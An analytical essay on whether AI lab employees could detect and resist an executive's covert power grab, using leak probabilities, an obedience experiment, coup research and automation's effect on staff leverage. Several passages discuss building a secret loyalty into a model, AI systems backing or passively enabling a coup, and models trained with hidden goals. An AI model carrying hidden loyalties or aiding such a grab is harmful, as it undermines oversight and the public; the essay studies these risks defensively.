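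AI labs do leak. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti 2026) reports that in March 2026 a journalist obtained a memo in which Amodei had attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. But if 3,000 employees had read a memo like that, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, a leak would be 95% likely. With five readers, the chance would be only 0.5%. Frequent leaks of widely read memos are therefore weak evidence about whether a small group could keep a secret. Albergotti also reports that Amodei had long shared his thoughts openly with staff on the company's messaging system, trusting them to keep what he said confidential. He had to apologise for the memo, so he now has a reason to tell them less.

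The formula also treats insiders' decisions as independent. They aren't, so a large number of insiders offers less protection than the formula implies. A leader chooses people he expects to stay silent, and they watch one another. A dismissal like those at OpenAI in October 2026 can frighten all of them at once. Suppose that in half of all groups each person has a 4% chance of talking in a year, and in the other half nobody would ever talk. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a leak among a hundred insiders falls from 87% to 49%. Among five insiders it falls only from 10% to 9%.

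Volkswagen's engineers, who shared the guilt for the emissions-cheating software, kept it secret for about nine years. If each of 20 engineers had a 2% chance of revealing it each year, the chance of a leak over nine years would have been 97%.

### Who would report it

Even an employee who sees something alarming may do much less about it than she expects. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). A researcher asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write an enthusiastic statement persuading other students to join a study of sensory deprivation. He told them that an earlier trial had caused panic and hallucinations, and that the statement must not mention this. He then left each student alone in a room with a mailbox and forms for anonymously reporting the study to a research ethics committee.

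The psychologists described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

If five insiders each independently had a 64.5% chance of reporting, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. If each had only a 9.4% chance, that would fall to 39%. A lab's leaders would badly overestimate its protection if they relied on what employees say they would do.

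The experiment is an imperfect guide to what employees of an AI lab would do. The students had only a few minutes and no colleagues to consult, whereas an engineer might think for weeks and call a lawyer. She would probably also regard a power grab as much more serious than a misleading advertisement for a study. On the other hand, the students lost nothing by reporting, while she might lose her job and her shares even if the law protected her report. The students also knew exactly what was wrong, but an engineer may see only that a project has moved to a smaller team, or that an executive wants fewer limits on his own access to a model. Hadshar expects people to find it hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power.

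Employees who do recognise a power grab also need to know that their colleagues would resist it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this problem among soldiers in *Seizing Power* (2014), drawing on interviews with people who had taken part in coup attempts in Ghana. Davidson summarises Singh's argument in a podcast interview, Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side will win. The plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, which is why plotters seize radio stations and announce victory. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers come to believe it and join the plotters, and the coup succeeds.

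Plotters have also used meetings for this, gathering the senior officers and announcing that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Some officers have agreed and others have given vague answers, so each one finds the claim plausible. Nobody objects, and the silence convinces those who were unsure. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way against a majority who oppose the coup, as long as the majority don't know they are a majority.

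An executive at a lab could do much the same with the heads of his research teams. Suppose eight of the ten oppose his plan, but each will speak only if she expects at least three others to support her. If he announces that the board and most of the team heads have already agreed, all eight may stay silent. Singh's account also suggests how staff could resist, because the outcome depends on what people expect of one another. If four of the eight had privately agreed beforehand on something they would never accept, each could count on the other three, and all four would speak. The remaining four could then safely join them.

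Engineers would find it harder to notice a covert power grab than soldiers would to notice a coup. Soldiers see tanks leave the barracks, but a lab's staff might not learn there was anything to resist until an executive no longer needed them.

### Leverage when AI does the research

Leaders of AI labs have depended on their researchers because nobody else could do the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, as Zvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The share had been under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and Claude still worked under human supervision. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the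 road to self-improving AI* (2026).

To see how this could affect a strike, let a be the share of the work that AI systems could do with no help from staff, and s the share of staff who stop working. If everyone's work counts equally, the lab loses

s × (1 − a)

of its output. When half the staff walk out, the loss is 50% if a is zero, 37% if a is 26%, and 5% if a is 90%. The labs' figures for 2026 overstate a, since people still supervised the work, so staff probably kept most of their leverage that year.

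If every training run still needs a dozen people who can diagnose its failures, those twelve can stop the lab even when AI does 99% of everything else. As automation advances, employees' leverage may therefore pass to fewer people before it disappears. Twelve people can coordinate more easily than a thousand, but an executive can also more easily fill twelve positions with loyal people.

AI systems that can run experiments on their own would also weaken a strike. While the lab waited for the strikers to give in, it would still get some return on the money it has committed to computing.

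In Pinckney and Trilling's data on democratic backsliding, insiders were most effective when they withheld cooperation, but their jobs had to be done by people. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that gave way because too much of society stopped cooperating. He thinks a government with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused.

### Why the check may still work

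In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a widely used AI system without anyone noticing. A leader who wanted to do so would still have needed skilled help at that time, including from some of the people best able to understand what he was doing.

He would also have to recruit those helpers, and the leak formula leaves out the people who refuse. If one in three people he approaches agrees, he has to approach about 15 to recruit five, and ten refuse. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of reporting him, about the same as in the Amsterdam experiment, there is a 65% chance that at least one does so before the project starts. He could reduce this risk by approaching only close friends, or by giving people tasks without explaining the purpose. Google's engineers, for example, could not tell whether their work was helping Dragonfly. But if he misleads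 more people, more of them may work out the purpose.

Employees who expose a power grab need far fewer allies than employees who want to cancel a contract. Google's staff had to persuade leaders to give up military work that many other people supported. Almost nobody outside a small group would support an executive's secret plan to take over a country, and Hadshar accepts this as the strongest objection to her fears. An engineer with convincing documents could turn politicians, rival companies and most of her colleagues against the executive. But people would have to believe her, and a war or mass unemployment might distract them. Hadshar also worries that AI could make many influential people rich enough to stop caring.

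Fear of exposure could prevent an attempt altogether. If q is the chance of exposure, G what a leader gains by succeeding and L what he loses if someone exposes him, he should give up when

q > G / (G + L)

If a leader thinks prison and disgrace would be four times as bad as success would be good, he should give up once q, the chance of exposure, is above 20%. With twelve insiders who each have a 2% chance of talking in a given year, q passes 20% within a year. Forethought expects that many potential plotters would be opportunists, who would act only if an opportunity arose, so even modest obstacles could deter them. A leader who is sure that his people are loyal may ignore the calculation.

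### Keeping staff in the way

Most proposals to preserve this check would make a power grab require more people, or let more people see what is going on. Forethought recommends that companies tell many employees, as well as officials, legislators and outside auditors, what their models can do and who is using how much computing power. If 20 employees instead of five could see how executives used an unreleased model, the chance of a leak within a year would rise from 10% to 33% in the example above. The labs would object that spies could exploit wider access, but employees could see that an executive was using an enormous amount of computing power at night without learning how to build the model.

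The paper also recommends that companies divide the development of a model among several teams, have more than one person review all the code, and apply security rules to the most senior executives. Different teams of people should still control different stages after AI systems can do all of this work. A company would then be keeping employees whose labour it no longer needed, partly because they could refuse. That would be expensive, and a competitor without them could move faster.

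Employees could also have access to the same models as executives. An engineer who suspects that a model has a secret loyalty will find it hard to check using a weaker model. One proposal is to share the best AI research systems with staff on several teams and with auditors, but to share the most dangerous abilities less widely, because giving hacking tools to several thousand people creates a different risk.

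AI systems could take over part of the employees' role by refusing to help with a power grab. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation past power grabs needed, and says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote it mainly for its general-access models. Leaders could train another model without such a rule, and employees would have to notice that they had done so.

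A refusal may also achieve little if it stays private. Davidson told Filan that a plotter with 10% of the AI systems on his side could succeed if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But for now, Anthropic's constitution largely rules out Claude reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement.

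False alarms are a serious problem. If one request in ten million is part of a real plot, and an AI system wrongly raises the alarm once in every 100,000 innocent requests, it would send about 100 false reports for every true one. Safety researchers would trigger many of the false reports, because they deliberately build models with hidden goals to learn how to detect such goals. A few trusted employees could check a hundred reports, but a newspaper or police force that received them directly would soon stop reading them.

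The people who receive reports about lab leaders would also gain power. Hadshar told Qureshi that measures aimed at one kind of power grab might only make another kind more likely. If the reports went only to the White House, for example, a president could use them to bring a company under his control. Wiblin argues that the most dangerous arrangement would give control of AI companies to the people who already command the armed forces and intelligence services. If the same report went to employees, an independent director and a state official, none of them would be the only one who knew.

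Leaders would find some of these measures easier to remove than others. An executive can cancel an internal policy, but he can't on his own change a rule written into a government contract or a law. Employees are in the best position to demand such commitments while the lab still needs their work for its research.
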